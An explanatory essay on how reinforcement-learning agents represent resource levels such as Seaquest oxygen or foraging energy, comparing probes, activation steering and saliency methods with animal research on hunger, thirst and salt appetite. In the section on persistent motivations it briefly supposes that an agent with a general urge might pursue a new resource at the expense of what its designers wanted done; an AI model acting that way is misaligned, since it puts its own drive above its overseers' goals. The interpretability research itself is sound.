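# Looking for need states inside trained agents: how resource levels are represented and when they motivate behaviour

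## What researchers look for inside a trained agent

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives rewards, and training makes the actions that led to reward more frequent. Many of these environments include a resource that can run out, such as a game character's health or a simulated animal's energy. To do well there, an agent has to behave differently when the resource is low, and normally something in its neural network differs too. Researchers can read and change the numbers inside the network to study what differs and whether it works at all like hunger or thirst in an animal.

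One example is the Atari 2600 game Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and picks up divers. According to *Seaquest*, the Farama Foundation's documentation of a research version of the game, oxygen falls at a constant rate and the submarine blows up if it does not surface in time. A player who surfaces with fewer than six divers on board loses one of them. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) point out in *Graying the black box* that a player who surfaces with none loses a life. An agent therefore cannot simply surface whenever its oxygen is low.

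Suppose a trained agent consistently surfaces before its oxygen runs out. Its network could simply contain a copy of the oxygen bar, in the form of internal numbers that rise and fall with the bar but have little effect on the agent's behaviour. It could instead contain a trigger that makes the agent go up when the bar is nearly empty and a diver is on board, while the oxygen level makes no difference in any other situation. Or it could contain something like an urge for air, a single quantity that grows as the oxygen falls and shifts many choices together, such as how deep to dive, whether to chase a shark along the sea floor and how far to detour for a diver. Only the urge would be a need state, meaning an internal variable that rises with a deficit and changes several behaviours, in several contexts, in ways that tend to remove the deficit. A need state is close to what *Linking Homeostasis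 to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) calls a drive, the process that links a bodily need to the behaviour that meets it.

Watching the submarine surface in Seaquest does not show whether the network controlling it represents oxygen. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) places a hand-written rule outside a Seaquest network. The rule takes its information from the game simulator and replaces any action that would break one of two conditions: the submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, and it must not surface without divers while it has enough oxygen. The submarine therefore comes up for air whether or not anything in the network corresponds to oxygen.

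### The parts of an agent and the tools for studying them

Researchers usually examine the policy network, a neural network that turns what the agent observes into probabilities of actions. Seaquest has 18 actions (do nothing, fire, eight directions, and the same eight directions while firing), and on a given frame the network might give "up" a probability of 0.7 and spread the rest over the other 17. The network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, between the picture and those probabilities. Activations change from frame to frame, while the network's weights stay fixed after training. If anything in the network corresponds to the submarine's oxygen level during play, it should be an activation, or a combination of activations, that changes when the oxygen does.

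Reward is the number the agent receives after each action, and training adjusts the agent's weights so that it collects more reward over time. In Seaquest the reward is the change in score. A shark is worth 20 points at the start of the game, and surfacing with a full load of divers earns a bonus for the oxygen left. Running out of air doesn't lower the score, but the agent loses a submarine and the points it could still have scored with it. Most of the benefit of surfacing therefore comes much later, and *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019) gives this delay as the reason resurfacing is hard to learn.

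Many agents deal with late rewards by means of a value estimate, the network's prediction of the total future reward from its present situation. The total normally gives later rewards less weight:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after it, and γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, a point earned 100 steps later counts for about 0.37 of a point now. In Seaquest, a well-trained value estimate should fall as the submarine's air tank empties far from the surface, because the game is likely to end sooner. But it should also fall when three sharks close in on a submarine with a full tank, so falling when air runs low is not enough to make the estimate a need for air.

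Some agents have no action probabilities. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained networks on Seaquest and six other Atari games using only the screen, the score changes, the end-of-game signal and the list of possible actions. Their deep Q-network estimates a value for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value, apart from occasional random moves. The question about oxygen is the same for both kinds of network, but with a deep Q-network the agent chooses "up" because it has the highest predicted reward.

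The network that Mnih and colleagues trained also has hardly any memory, because its input is only the last four frames. Other agents have a recurrent state: activations that the network carries from one time step to the next, so that an event from long ago can still affect the next action. If the oxygen bar in Seaquest were blacked out, an agent with a recurrent state could still surface the submarine in time by counting the steps since its last refill, because the oxygen falls at a constant rate. The four-frame network could not keep such a count. A recurrent agent might also count while the bar is visible, and a modified game can help to expose this. *HackAtari* (2024), a collection of altered Atari games, includes a Seaquest in which the bar stays full. If an agent kept surfacing there at its old intervals, with no divers to deliver, it would almost certainly not be relying on the bar.

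To find out whether a network's activations carry the oxygen level, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen quantity from those activations. For the submarine, they would save the activations on several thousand frames, together with the true oxygen level from the game's memory. They would then fit the probe, often just a weighted sum of the activations, on some of the games and test its predictions on the others. If the predictions are good, oxygen is a tracked quantity, meaning that a researcher can read it from the activations. It may still have no effect on behaviour, because the rest of the network need not use the combination of activations that the probe picked out. Hayes (2026), in *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability*, therefore requires researchers to back up decoding with perturbation, which means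 disturbing the suspected mechanism and checking whether anything changes.

Activation steering is one way to test whether an agent's internal representation of a resource affects its behaviour. A researcher changes the activations while the network runs, without retraining it, and watches what the agent does. In Seaquest, one could take the average activations at low oxygen, subtract the average at high oxygen, and add the difference while the tank is full. If the submarine then heads for the surface, those activations have some influence on surfacing and do more than record the oxygen level. A trigger for surfacing would produce the same result as an urge for air, so the experimenter would have to look at what else changed.

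### How the resource level gets into the network

What a successful probe shows depends on where the network got the information. Games often draw the resource level on the screen. Seaquest has an oxygen bar, and the frames in *Deep Reinforcement Learning From Raw Pixels in Doom* (2016), which trains agents on the shooting game Doom, show the player's health and ammunition at the bottom. A probe could recover the oxygen level from the Seaquest screen without any agent, since the length of a bar is little more than a count of bright pixels. Finding the level in a network's last layers is still of some interest, and Zahavy and colleagues found that the last-layer activations of a Seaquest network grouped partly by oxygen. But such a network has kept, and perhaps sharpened, a quantity that the game's designers had already calculated and displayed.

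Other environments give the agent the level as a number, so the network does not have to find the bar in the image. JAXAtari's *Seaquest Environment* provides the same submarine game but gives the oxygen level as an integer from 0 to 255, in a list with the positions of sharks and divers. In the health-gathering experiment of *ViZDoom* (2016), a research platform based on Doom, the agent received health and ammunition as numbers that bypassed the image-processing layers.

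Hayes's agents are also of this type. They forage on a 7-by-7 grid, and their energy is one of seven input numbers. Hayes reports that a probe could still detect low energy after he removed the explicitly energy-related features from its data, which indicates that the information had spread through the network. This is weak evidence that the agent derived the information itself, because it received its current energy level as an input at every step, and other activations could carry information from that input.

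The remaining possibility is that the level stays hidden. The agent gets neither a bar nor a number and has to infer its condition from memory, from what it has eaten, say, and how long ago. Only then does a successful probe show that the agent built the variable itself. The current input does not contain the level, so the activations can carry it only if the network has combined earlier inputs according to some approximation of the rule by which the level changes. (The experimenter has to make sure that nothing else gives the level away. If a hungry character walked more slowly, the screen would leak its hunger.)

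Cho, Lee and Yoon (2021), in *Inducing Functions through Reinforcement Learning without Task Specification*, describe an agent that meets a predator, prey, rotten food or nothing, each represented by images of handwritten digits, and chooses to stay, run or eat. Its hunger rises by 0.05 per step, or by 0.15 if it runs, and drops to zero when it eats something. Hunger above 0.7 can kill it. A second variable, sickness, follows its own rules. The agent gets a reward of 1 for every step it survives, and it receives its hunger and sickness levels only at the first step.

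An agent with constant access to its hunger and sickness values survived about 40 steps on average, while one with no access survived fewer than 20. The agent that had to remember the values survived close to 40. Across 200 test episodes, the output of its recurrent part correlated with true hunger at 0.98 and with true sickness at 0.95, although nobody had trained it to predict either.

However, the design helped the agent considerably. The recurrent part outputs exactly two numbers, one for each hidden variable. At the first step, the decision-making part receives the true hunger and sickness through the same two inputs that carry the recurrent output from then on, which encouraged the recurrent part to keep the same format. The agent still had to learn from survival alone how to update the two values. A network with hundreds of free activations might learn that as well, but nothing would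 encourage it to store hunger as a single number.

Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024), in *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, compared hidden and supplied levels in a richer world. Their agent looks for food in a three-dimensional field built with the Doom engine, where objects raise its satiety by up to 50 points or lower it by up to 25. Satiety runs from 0 to 100 and falls steadily, and the agent dies at 0. The researchers trained networks with and without a recurrent state, and with and without an extra input that gave the current satiety. In networks with neither, satiety did not predict the value estimate, as one would expect. It did in recurrent networks without the extra input, so memory had allowed them to keep some estimate of how full they were.

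The agents represent satiety partly because the reward on every frame equalled their current satiety, so a network that predicts future reward has to approximate satiety if it can. Their behaviour is more informative. Agents that received satiety as an input often stopped in front of food when they were nearly full and ate it later, which reduced waste. Recurrent agents without the input did not do this, and they wasted more food than agents with no memory.

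Some of that waste may only reflect success, since an agent that finds food more often will more often be nearly full when it eats. The agents' internal estimate may also be accurate enough to shift the value but too rough for timing meals. In either case, these agents developed a hunger-like variable without a display to copy it from, but it did not control eating the way the supplied number did.

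### Why the contents of the network matter

These questions bear on a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives agents persistent motivations that would carry over into situations unlike those of training. One view is that it will, because drive-like variables make learning easier. Low oxygen matters to nearly everything a submarine does, and a network that computes the shortage once and uses it in every choice has less to learn than one that needs a separate response for each scene. Cho and colleagues argue along these lines for internal functions in general, which they expect to arise wherever the environment rewards them and the network has room for them. The opposite view is that training builds only situation-specific responses, because reward depends on what the agent did in the situations that occurred, and habits tied to particular scenes can earn the same score as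 a general urge. Hayes likewise warns that a successful policy may rest on brittle action mappings or shortcut cues. On either view, a probe might read the oxygen level perfectly from the network. The views differ on what the submarine would do in a new game with no oxygen bar and no familiar surface to rise to, where air came from somewhere else. An agent with an urge for air should start looking for the new source and give up other things to reach it, possibly including things its designers wanted done, while an agent with only the old habits would have no particular reason to.

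## What would make an internal variable a need state

Psychologists who study animals have long faced the problem that the Seaquest submarine presents. They can watch a rat eat, run to a feeder or press a lever, and they can count the hours since its last meal, but they cannot see its hunger. Macmillan's *6.1 General Principles of Motivation*, a textbook chapter, therefore treats drives as hypothetical constructs, internal conditions that researchers infer from behaviour, such as an animal working harder for food or putting up with discomfort to get it. In a trained agent, by contrast, researchers can inspect every activation, but the activations are unlabelled. The arguments over whether hunger and thirst are single internal quantities are a good guide to what to look for among them.

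### Drive and thirst as intervening variables

Yoshida and colleagues' idea of drive comes from the American psychologist Clark Hull, who published an influential theory of it in 1943. The separate idea of a need also comes from Hull, and means a departure of the body from its best condition, such as too little water. A trained agent can easily have a need without a drive, because its energy may be low while nothing in its network turns the shortage into action.

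Hull's drive was also a general energiser that strengthened whatever habits were active at the time, whether or not they helped. Separate internal stimuli, different for each need, steered a hungry animal towards food and a thirsty one towards water. A network could contain something like the general drive, such as a variable that makes the agent move faster and press more buttons whenever any resource runs low. That variable would not be a need state for oxygen, because it would not favour going up for air over other actions.

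If eating were the only sign of hunger, saying that a rat ate because it was hungry would explain nothing. *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule*, a paper on rats written after Hull's book, describes how learning theorists avoided this circularity. They defined a drive by something the experimenter does, such as withholding food for a stated number of hours, and by several kinds of behaviour that change with the length of deprivation, such as running, bar pressing and eating. Satiation, which ends the drive, was an implicit third part of the definition. According to the paper, Hull stated the laws connecting deprivation with drive only loosely.

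Animals also eat when they lack nothing, in anticipation of a future need. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) describes the failure to explain this as a major drawback of Hull's theory. A need state in a trained agent might therefore track a future shortage as well as a present one, so eating when full is not evidence against it.

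In a 1959 chapter, *Liberalization of Basic S-R Concepts*, Neal Miller made the classic case for placing a single quantity between causes and effects. His example was thirst. An experimenter can make a rat thirsty by withholding water, feeding it dry food or injecting it with salt solution. The thirst then shows in how much the rat drinks, how fast it presses a bar for water and how much bitter quinine it takes to put it off drinking. Linking each cause directly to each effect takes nine relations, while linking them through thirst takes six, three leading into it and three leading out. In general, m causes and n effects require m × n relations without the middle variable and m + n with it. The middle variable saves nothing when there are two of each, but with ten of each it reduces 100 relations to 20.

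A shorter description doesn't prove that the variable exists, but Miller's arrangement also implies something that an experimenter can check. If every cause acts through one quantity T, each effect depends on T alone:

drinking = f₁(T), bar pressing = f₂(T), quinine tolerated = f₃(T)

Suppose a day without water and a certain dose of salt make rats drink the same amount. As long as drinking rises steadily with thirst, both treatments must have produced the same level of thirst, T, so they should also produce the same rate of pressing and the same tolerance of quinine. If the rats given salt drink as much but press half as often, at least one cause influences at least one effect other than through T. *Black box inference* (1998), by the philosopher Elliott Sober, proposed an empirical procedure for deciding between models with and without an intervening variable, and applied it to a conditioning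 experiment and to the question of whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind.

The same comparison would work on any agent that can run short of a resource in more than one way. In the digit-image world of Cho and colleagues, two running steps add as much hunger as six quiet ones. If a single hunger variable governs the agent's choices, the agent should behave the same way after either sequence, provided its sickness is also the same. If it eats more readily after running, it may have learned a habit of eating after fleeing.

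### Rats that had never been short of salt

Several measures of need may agree only because the animal or agent has learned separately, in each situation, which actions are rewarded when it is short of something. A revaluation test addresses this possibility. The experimenter changes how much the animal needs an outcome, then checks whether its behaviour adjusts before it has had any chance to learn something new.

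Laboratory rats normally never run short of salt, a fact Robinson and Berridge (2013) used in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. They fitted 12 rats with a tube into the mouth. Whenever a particular metal lever slid into the cage, along with a sound such as a tone, the rats then received a pulse of salt solution about three times as salty as seawater. Sugar solution followed a different lever on the opposite wall, and no solution followed a third lever. The rats received the solutions whatever they did. After at least 50 pairings, they turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall, but approached and nibbled the sugar lever.

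One night the researchers injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone that together imitate the brain's signals of sodium deficiency. The next day they presented the levers without any solution. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed, grasped and nibbled it, and they pressed it down over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. They had only ever experienced the solution as disgusting, because they had not yet tasted it in their new condition. When they received it later that day, they showed facial signs of enjoyment 40 times as often as on any earlier day.

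The rats' interest in the sugar lever did not rise, and they almost never approached the blank one. The injections had therefore not just made them more active or more drawn to levers in general, as a general energiser of Hull's kind would. After five days with free access to salt, the rats partly returned to avoiding the salt lever. Ordinary learning does not easily explain this, because the last time they had tasted the solution at that strength, it had been pleasant.

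Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain works out the pull of a cue afresh when the animal meets it, from a memory of what the cue predicts and from the body's condition at that moment. They describe this with a formula from Zhang and colleagues' *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*:

current pull of the cue = (learned value + log κ) + γ × (value of what comes next)

The factor κ stands for the present state of the brain's reward circuits and γ discounts the future, as it does in reinforcement learning. Take an invented case in which the learned value is −2 and nothing of value comes next. In the condition in which the rat was trained, κ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the pull stays at −2. If salt deficiency raises κ to 20, the logarithm is about 3 and the pull becomes +1. The learned value has not changed at all. (For the formula to fit the other two levers, κ has to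 rise for the salt cue and stay near 1 for the sugar and blank cues, and the formula itself does not explain how that happens.)

An agent whose network stored only a low value for the lever would keep avoiding it until new experience raised that value. A network that received its salt level as an input might do better, but only if training had prepared it for a level it had never encountered. The experiment is hard to copy in software because most agents have run low on every resource many times before training ends. The experimenter therefore has to look for a combination of shortage and cue that never occurred during training.

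Robinson and Berridge allow that practice with the sugar lever may have helped the rats succeed, by making a metal lever something they could find attractive. More importantly, the salt lever was a signal that came and went, and the rats did not need to remember an action that would bring them salt. Robinson and Berridge point out that in earlier work, including experiments by Anthony Dickinson, rats that had learned actions for getting salt while they disliked it did not use those actions when salt-deprived until they had tasted salt in that state. Dickinson and Bernard Balleine later discussed this need to taste an outcome again.

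Studies disagree on this point. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* reports that rats respond more for salt when depleted, even if they have never been in that state before. Robinson and Berridge suggest that an older lever-pressing result of this kind can be reconciled with Dickinson's because a lever paired with salt is also a cue for salt, so pressing it mixes the two kinds of behaviour. Studies agree more about cues. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes several in which rats sought out and drank a sour or bitter liquid because it had once been mixed with salt, before they had tasted any salt in the depleted state. An appetite can thus govern one kind of behaviour immediately and another only after the animal has tasted what it lacks.

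In a separate set of 21 rats, Robinson and Berridge also measured Fos, a protein that neurons produce after a burst of activity. Salt deficiency alone raised Fos by more than 500 per cent in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. Deficiency together with the lever raised it in more places, and by as much as 1,700 per cent in one part of the accumbens. The state therefore existed without the cue, and the cue greatly amplified its effects. This fits the psychologist Frederick Toates's idea, described in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, that food, or a signal for food, produces intense motivation in a hungry animal and much less in a full one. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* likewise distinguishes the lasting sodium need, which biases behaviour as a whole towards seeking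 sodium, from the brief taste signal that triggers vigorous drinking. A need state in an agent could similarly have little visible effect on behaviour until the agent encountered something relevant to the need.

### Carrying information and using it

A thermometer and a rock lying in the sun both carry information about temperature, but only the thermometer has the function of indicating it. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes information, which is whatever one can learn from a thing's causal history, from representation, which depends on what the thing has the function of showing. It adds that, unlike information, a representation can be false. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) attributes a similar view of information to the philosopher Fred Dretske, on whose theory a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so, though other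 definitions of information are looser.

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into three criteria for neural networks that process language, and they apply just as well to a network that plays a game. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong. Harding offers these as building blocks for theories of representation and does not claim that they are a complete definition. The information part is a quantity:

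I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Z is the property, for example whether oxygen is high or low, and h is the pattern of activations. H(Z) is an observer's uncertainty about the oxygen, in bits, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains after the observer sees the activations. The difference is the amount of information the activations provide about the oxygen. If a probe succeeds, this difference is reasonably large, so the tracked quantities from the previous section meet the information criterion, but they may still fail the other two.

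To test whether the system uses the information, Harding proposes reducing it in the activations, leaving everything else in them unchanged, and checking whether performance suffers. Reducing the information is hard because nobody knows in what form the rest of the network reads it, so an intervention should make the predictions of every successful and plausible probe less certain. It is also hard to leave everything else unchanged, because the same activations encode several properties. In Seaquest, if the submarine tends to be deep when its oxygen is low, trying to erase the oxygen level might also damage information about depth, and the agent might then play worse for a reason unrelated to oxygen.

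The requirement that a representation can be wrong is meant to help explain failures. If a submarine surfaces with a full tank because its network treats the tank as empty, it helps to describe the cause as a mistaken representation. Harding judges correctness by the task the system has learned to do. Activations are incorrect if the rest of the network, handling them as usual, treats the input as having a property that it lacks. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the requirement on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves, and so should not be part of a test for whether a representation exists. The disagreement makes little practical difference for trained agents, because an experimenter who sets an oxygen variable to "low" while the tank is full deliberately makes the variable wrong and can also see from the submarine's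 response whether the network uses it.

A representation can meet all three of Harding's criteria without motivating anything. For example, a navigation network may represent the position of a wall, use it to steer and sometimes get it wrong, but that representation is not a need state. The additional requirements for a need state have to come from the work on animals.

### Five tests

1. Tracking: the variable follows the deficit. It should rise as the resource runs down, whatever caused the loss, and it may also rise when the agent can expect a loss. A probe is the usual instrument.

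2. Causal effect: changing the variable changes behaviour. Activation steering is the usual instrument, and the variable passes if the agent acts as it would under a real shortage.

3. Breadth: the variable affects several behaviours, and in ways that tend to remove the deficit. Miller's three measures of thirst are a good model, because drinking more, working harder and tolerating a bad taste have little in common except that they help to get water. An intervention that made an agent do more of everything would fail, as it would if the salt-deprived rats had rushed at all three levers.

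4. Transfer: the effect carries over to new situations. The agent should respond sensibly to a source of supply that it has never met while in need, and it should do so on the first encounter. The salt lever is the standard here. The experimenter has to know what happened in training, because a situation that looks new to a person may be one the agent has met thousands of times.

5. Persistence and relief: the variable persists without an outside cue and falls when the agent has met its need. An agent may pass an empty room with no food, no feeder and no energy display, and the variable should still be there when it comes out. A sensor inside the agent's simulated body does not count as an outside cue, since animals also receive signals of hunger from their own bodies.

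Breadth and transfer both depend on causal effect. If changing the variable does nothing, there is no effect to be broad or to transfer, and the variable is at most a record. Tracking and persistence are much easier to satisfy, and a fuel gauge passes both. An agent could pass all five tests whether or not it felt anything, although Laurencon and colleagues mention that drive theories describe a deviation from the body's ideal condition as discomfort.

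### Three invented agents

Three hypothetical agents live in a simple world where they can look for food. Their energy, e, runs from 0 (about to die) to 1 (full). A sensor in each agent's simulated body reports e at every step, and each network contains an activation that equals e exactly, so a probe can read e perfectly from all three.

Agent A approaches any food it sees with a probability of 0.62, whatever its energy. Agent B approaches food with a probability that depends on its shortage:

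p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(4(1 − e) − 2)))

The value p is the logistic function of 4(1 − e) − 2, where e is the agent's energy. It rises as energy falls, from about 0.17 when e is 0.9 to 0.5 when e is 0.5 and about 0.77 when e is 0.2. Agent C's energy affects its behaviour in only one way. When e falls below 0.3, the agent walks to the north-east corner, where the feeder stood throughout its training.

An observer who saw agents A and B only when their energy was about 0.38 could not tell them apart by how often they approached food, because both would approach it with probability 0.62. Their behaviour clearly differs over a wider range of energy levels. If energy is 0.9 half of the time and 0.2 the other half, knowing the energy level provides one bit of information. Each agent's activations carry the full bit. A single decision about whether to approach food carries about 0.28 bits for agent B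 and none for agent A.

Suppose an experimenter sets the internal copy of e to 0.2 while the real energy is 0.9. Agent A still approaches food with a probability of 0.62. Agent B's probability jumps from 0.17 to 0.77, and agent C walks to its corner although it is nearly full. Agents B and C both pass the test of causal effect, and an experiment that recorded only visits to a feeder in the north-east corner might well find no difference between them. Such an experiment would also show that both can misrepresent their energy. If agent B's sensor stuck at 0.2, the agent would keep eating long after it was full.

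The formula for approaching food describes only one behaviour, so breadth requires further assumptions about agent B. Suppose the same shortage, 4(1 − e), also governs whether it wades through cold water to reach food, with 3 in place of 2 in the formula. Its probability of wading is then about 0.07 when e is 0.9 and 0.55 when e is 0.2. Suppose the shortage also governs whether agent B keeps exploring an area without food, with the sign reversed, so that the probability falls from 0.83 to 0.23 between the same two energy levels. The experimenter's single change to the internal copy now shifts all three behaviours in directions that help agent B to eat, whereas in agent C it still produces only the walk to the corner.

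Suppose, as a test of transfer, that berries appeared in training only when the agents' energy was about 0.9, and that agent B's network treats berries as food. In training, agent B approached berries 17 per cent of the time. When it first sees one at an energy of 0.2, it approaches with a probability of 0.77, much as the rats went to the salt lever. An agent with a separate habit for berries would still approach 17 per cent of the time. Agent C walks past the berry to the corner, even if the experimenter has moved the feeder to the other side of the room.

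| Test | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | passes | passes | passes |
| Causal effect | fails | passes | passes |
| Breadth | fails | passes | fails |
| Transfer | fails | passes | fails |
| Persistence and relief | passes | passes | passes |

Agent A passes two tests even though its activation only tracks its energy and its motivation to eat doesn't depend on that energy, so counting passes would be misleading. Agent C has a trigger like the one imagined for the submarine, and its walk to the corner helps only if the world stays as it was in training. Even a perfect probe for e could not distinguish the three agents.

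### When animal drives fail the tests

Agent B is tidier than any animal. In the late 1950s the ethologist Robert Hinde objected to the idea of unitary drives, partly because different measures of a supposedly single drive often disagreed. He thought that a single name encourages researchers to look for a single mechanism where there may be many. If hunger in animals isn't one variable, it would be odd to require a neural network to have one variable for it.

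Miller found such a disagreement in his own research. With Bailey and Stevenson, he studied rats with damage to the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, and found that they ate more food while other measures suggested that they were less hungry. An experimenter who recorded only food intake would have called them hungrier. By the reasoning about T above, either the damage affected eating without acting through hunger, or there was no single hunger for it to act on.

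Different needs also depend on different brain mechanisms. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens of salt-deprived animals did not affect their salt appetite, though it changed their water intake. Yet shutting down the accumbens itself had weakened the motivational side of salt appetite. These results are stronger evidence against one general drive behind all needs than against a distinct state for salt, which could act through other signals in the same region. Salt-deprived rats' difficulty with learned actions is harder to reconcile with a distinct salt state, because it arises within a single appetite. Salt appetite would fail the transfer test on Dickinson's results alone but pass easily on the salt lever results.

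One reply is that the tests allow degrees. A variable might shift eight of the ten behaviours that bear on a shortage, or only two. Its effect might carry over to new kinds of food but not to new ways of getting food. Salt appetite in rats would then score high on most tests and in the middle on transfer, and it would be reasonable to call an agent's variable with a similar profile a need state. Miller's scheme also allows some disagreement between measures. Bar pressing may depend on tiredness as well as thirst, so two equally thirsty rats may press at different rates. An experimenter can hold tiredness constant and check whether the measures then agree.

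This reply is reasonable, but if partial passes count, agent C could look like a weak case of hunger instead of a trigger, because almost any variable with a causal effect will affect more than one behaviour somewhere. Researchers can limit the problem by listing, before they intervene, the behaviours that a shortage should change and those it should not. For agent C, the list might include approaching visible food, taking a longer route to it, accepting a risk on the way and walking to the old feeder. Setting the agent's internal energy to 0.2 would change only the last of these.

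## Maps and saliency images of game-playing networks

In agents A, B and C, the experimenter already knew which activation was energy. A real network has hundreds of unlabelled activations, and in early studies of game-playing networks researchers mostly tried to interpret them by eye, using maps of activations, images of the pixels that affected the output, and charts of an agent's memory. Several of these studies discuss oxygen in Seaquest, which is easy to see on the screen and which many agents handled badly.

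### A map of 120,000 game states

Zahavy and colleagues recorded 120,000 game states while a deep Q-network played Seaquest. For each state they saved the 512 activations of the last hidden layer, from which the network computes its action values. To display them they used t-SNE, a method that places similar activation patterns near each other on a flat map. (They first reduced the 512 numbers to 50 with a simpler method, because the data set was large.) t-SNE gives every pair of states a similarity p, which is high if their activations are close, and a second similarity q, which depends on the distance d between their points on the map:

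q ∝ 1 / (1 + d²)

Two points 1 unit apart get 1/2 before scaling, and two points 3 units apart get 1/10. The method moves the points until the q values match the p values as closely as possible. The penalty is heaviest for separating states with similar activations, so those states usually end up close together, but the distance between two faraway groups means little.

t-SNE never receives the oxygen level. The researchers coloured the finished map by quantities they had extracted from the game, such as oxygen, the number of enemies and the number of divers on board, and clicked on points to see the corresponding screens. The map had two main divisions, one between low and high oxygen and the other between states with and without a collected diver.

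The value estimates correlated strongly with the remaining oxygen, but also with the number of enemies on the screen. They did not rise when a diver was available or on board, or when the submarine was about to refuel. That is odd if the estimates reflect a need for air, because a submarine that is low on oxygen but just below the surface with a diver on board is about to be safe. Perhaps the network had linked a short oxygen bar to the game ending but had not linked refuelling to the game continuing. The submarine also scores nothing from enemies while it refuels, which may have cancelled out the benefit of more oxygen in the estimates.

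With a diver on board, the submarine kept shooting until its oxygen reached a critical level, then surfaced and refilled. This is very close to the trigger imagined for Seaquest at the start. The agent had learned the routine imperfectly, and in one region of the map it surfaced before it had used its available oxygen. Without a diver, it had learned not to surface completely, so as its oxygen fell it rose to just below the surface and kept shooting there.

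An urge for air should also have sent the submarine looking for a diver, because it could not refill without one, but it did not go looking. It never explored the bottom of the screen, never held more than two divers, and scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. However, the agent may not have learned that divers make refuelling possible, just as a thirsty rat will not press a lever if it has never learned that the lever delivers water. We cannot tell from the map whether the agent lacks the urge or has it but does not know how to satisfy it.

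The network's activations may instead divide by oxygen only because states with a short oxygen bar look alike. Some groups on the map clearly reflect the look of the screen. Two low-oxygen groups contain frames in which the bar flickers, and separate groups at the end of the game contain frames in which the submarine appears in black and white, turns into drops or disappears. A map of the raw screens, or of an untrained network's activations, would be a useful comparison. If it divided by oxygen in the same way, training would have had little to do with the division.

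The division by divers is better evidence that training shaped the activations. A collected diver changes only a few pixels but determines whether surfacing is safe. In a deep Q-network, each action value is essentially a weighted sum of the last-layer activations, so two states can have different action values only if they differ in that layer. This holds whether the network has a trigger for surfacing or a general urge for air, so the division doesn't show which one it has.

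Zahavy and colleagues use Breakout to argue that their networks represented more than pixels. The player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and can score many points by digging a tunnel and getting the ball above the wall. A bug sometimes let the ball through before the tunnel was complete. The network's activations for these states formed their own group, and its value estimates were as high as for states with a finished tunnel. The network had therefore learned something about what follows from the ball's position. This makes it more plausible that the Seaquest network had learned something similar about oxygen, but the researchers describe no Seaquest states in which the oxygen bar does not match the actual supply of air.

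### Which pixels affect the output

A saliency image shows how strongly a network's output depends on each pixel. The simplest method calculates the derivative of the output y with respect to the brightness xᵢ of each pixel i:

saliency of pixel i = |∂y / ∂xᵢ|

If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raised the value estimate by 0.05, that pixel's saliency would be about 5. Other methods blur part of the screen or hide a whole object, then measure how much the output changes.

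Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, applied several saliency methods to Seaquest agents. One agent used a dueling network, in which a value stream estimates how good the situation is and an advantage stream estimates how much better or worse each action is than the others. When the submarine was out of air, the value stream responded to the oxygen bar somewhat more than the advantage stream did. Yet this agent had never learned to surface, and it stayed at one depth and shot left or right at whatever came along. The researchers conclude that the agent recognised the bar as a sign that the episode would end but had not learned what to do about it.

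The structure of a dueling network explains how this is possible. Leaving out a correction that does not affect the choice of action, the network adds its two estimates:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is an action, V is the output of the value stream and A is the output of the advantage stream. Suppose V is 10 with a full tank and 4 with an empty one, while A is 2 for firing and −1 for going up. Firing then beats going up by 12 to 9 with a full tank and by 6 to 3 with an empty one. A change in V raises or lowers every action by the same amount, so the agent's choice stays the same. The value stream could follow the oxygen level perfectly and still have no influence on what a trained agent does. (It does affect learning, because training adjusts the network by means of these totals.)

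The images themselves may be unreliable. The clearest ones came from guided backpropagation, a variant of the derivative method that keeps only positive signals as it works back through the network. Julius Adebayo and colleagues had earlier randomised the weights of image classifiers and found that guided backpropagation still produced much the same images, as if it were detecting edges. An oxygen bar has sharp edges, so it might be highlighted in any network. Rosynski and colleagues reject this criticism for reinforcement learning, partly because their images changed with how well an agent was trained. Edge detection also would not explain stronger highlighting in the value stream, though the difference between the streams was small. Grad-CAM, another method Rosynski and colleagues used, did not highlight the oxygen bar or the collected divers, so a dark oxygen bar in a saliency image is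 poor evidence that a network does not use the oxygen level.

*Action Q-Transformer* (2023) describes an agent with built-in attention, a mechanism that weights parts of the screen and can be displayed directly. The agent attended to the oxygen gauge only when the oxygen was running out. The paper infers that the agent correctly recognised the need to replenish it. But the dueling agent that never surfaced also responded to the gauge when its air was gone, so this pattern of attention does not show whether an agent will act on the shortage.

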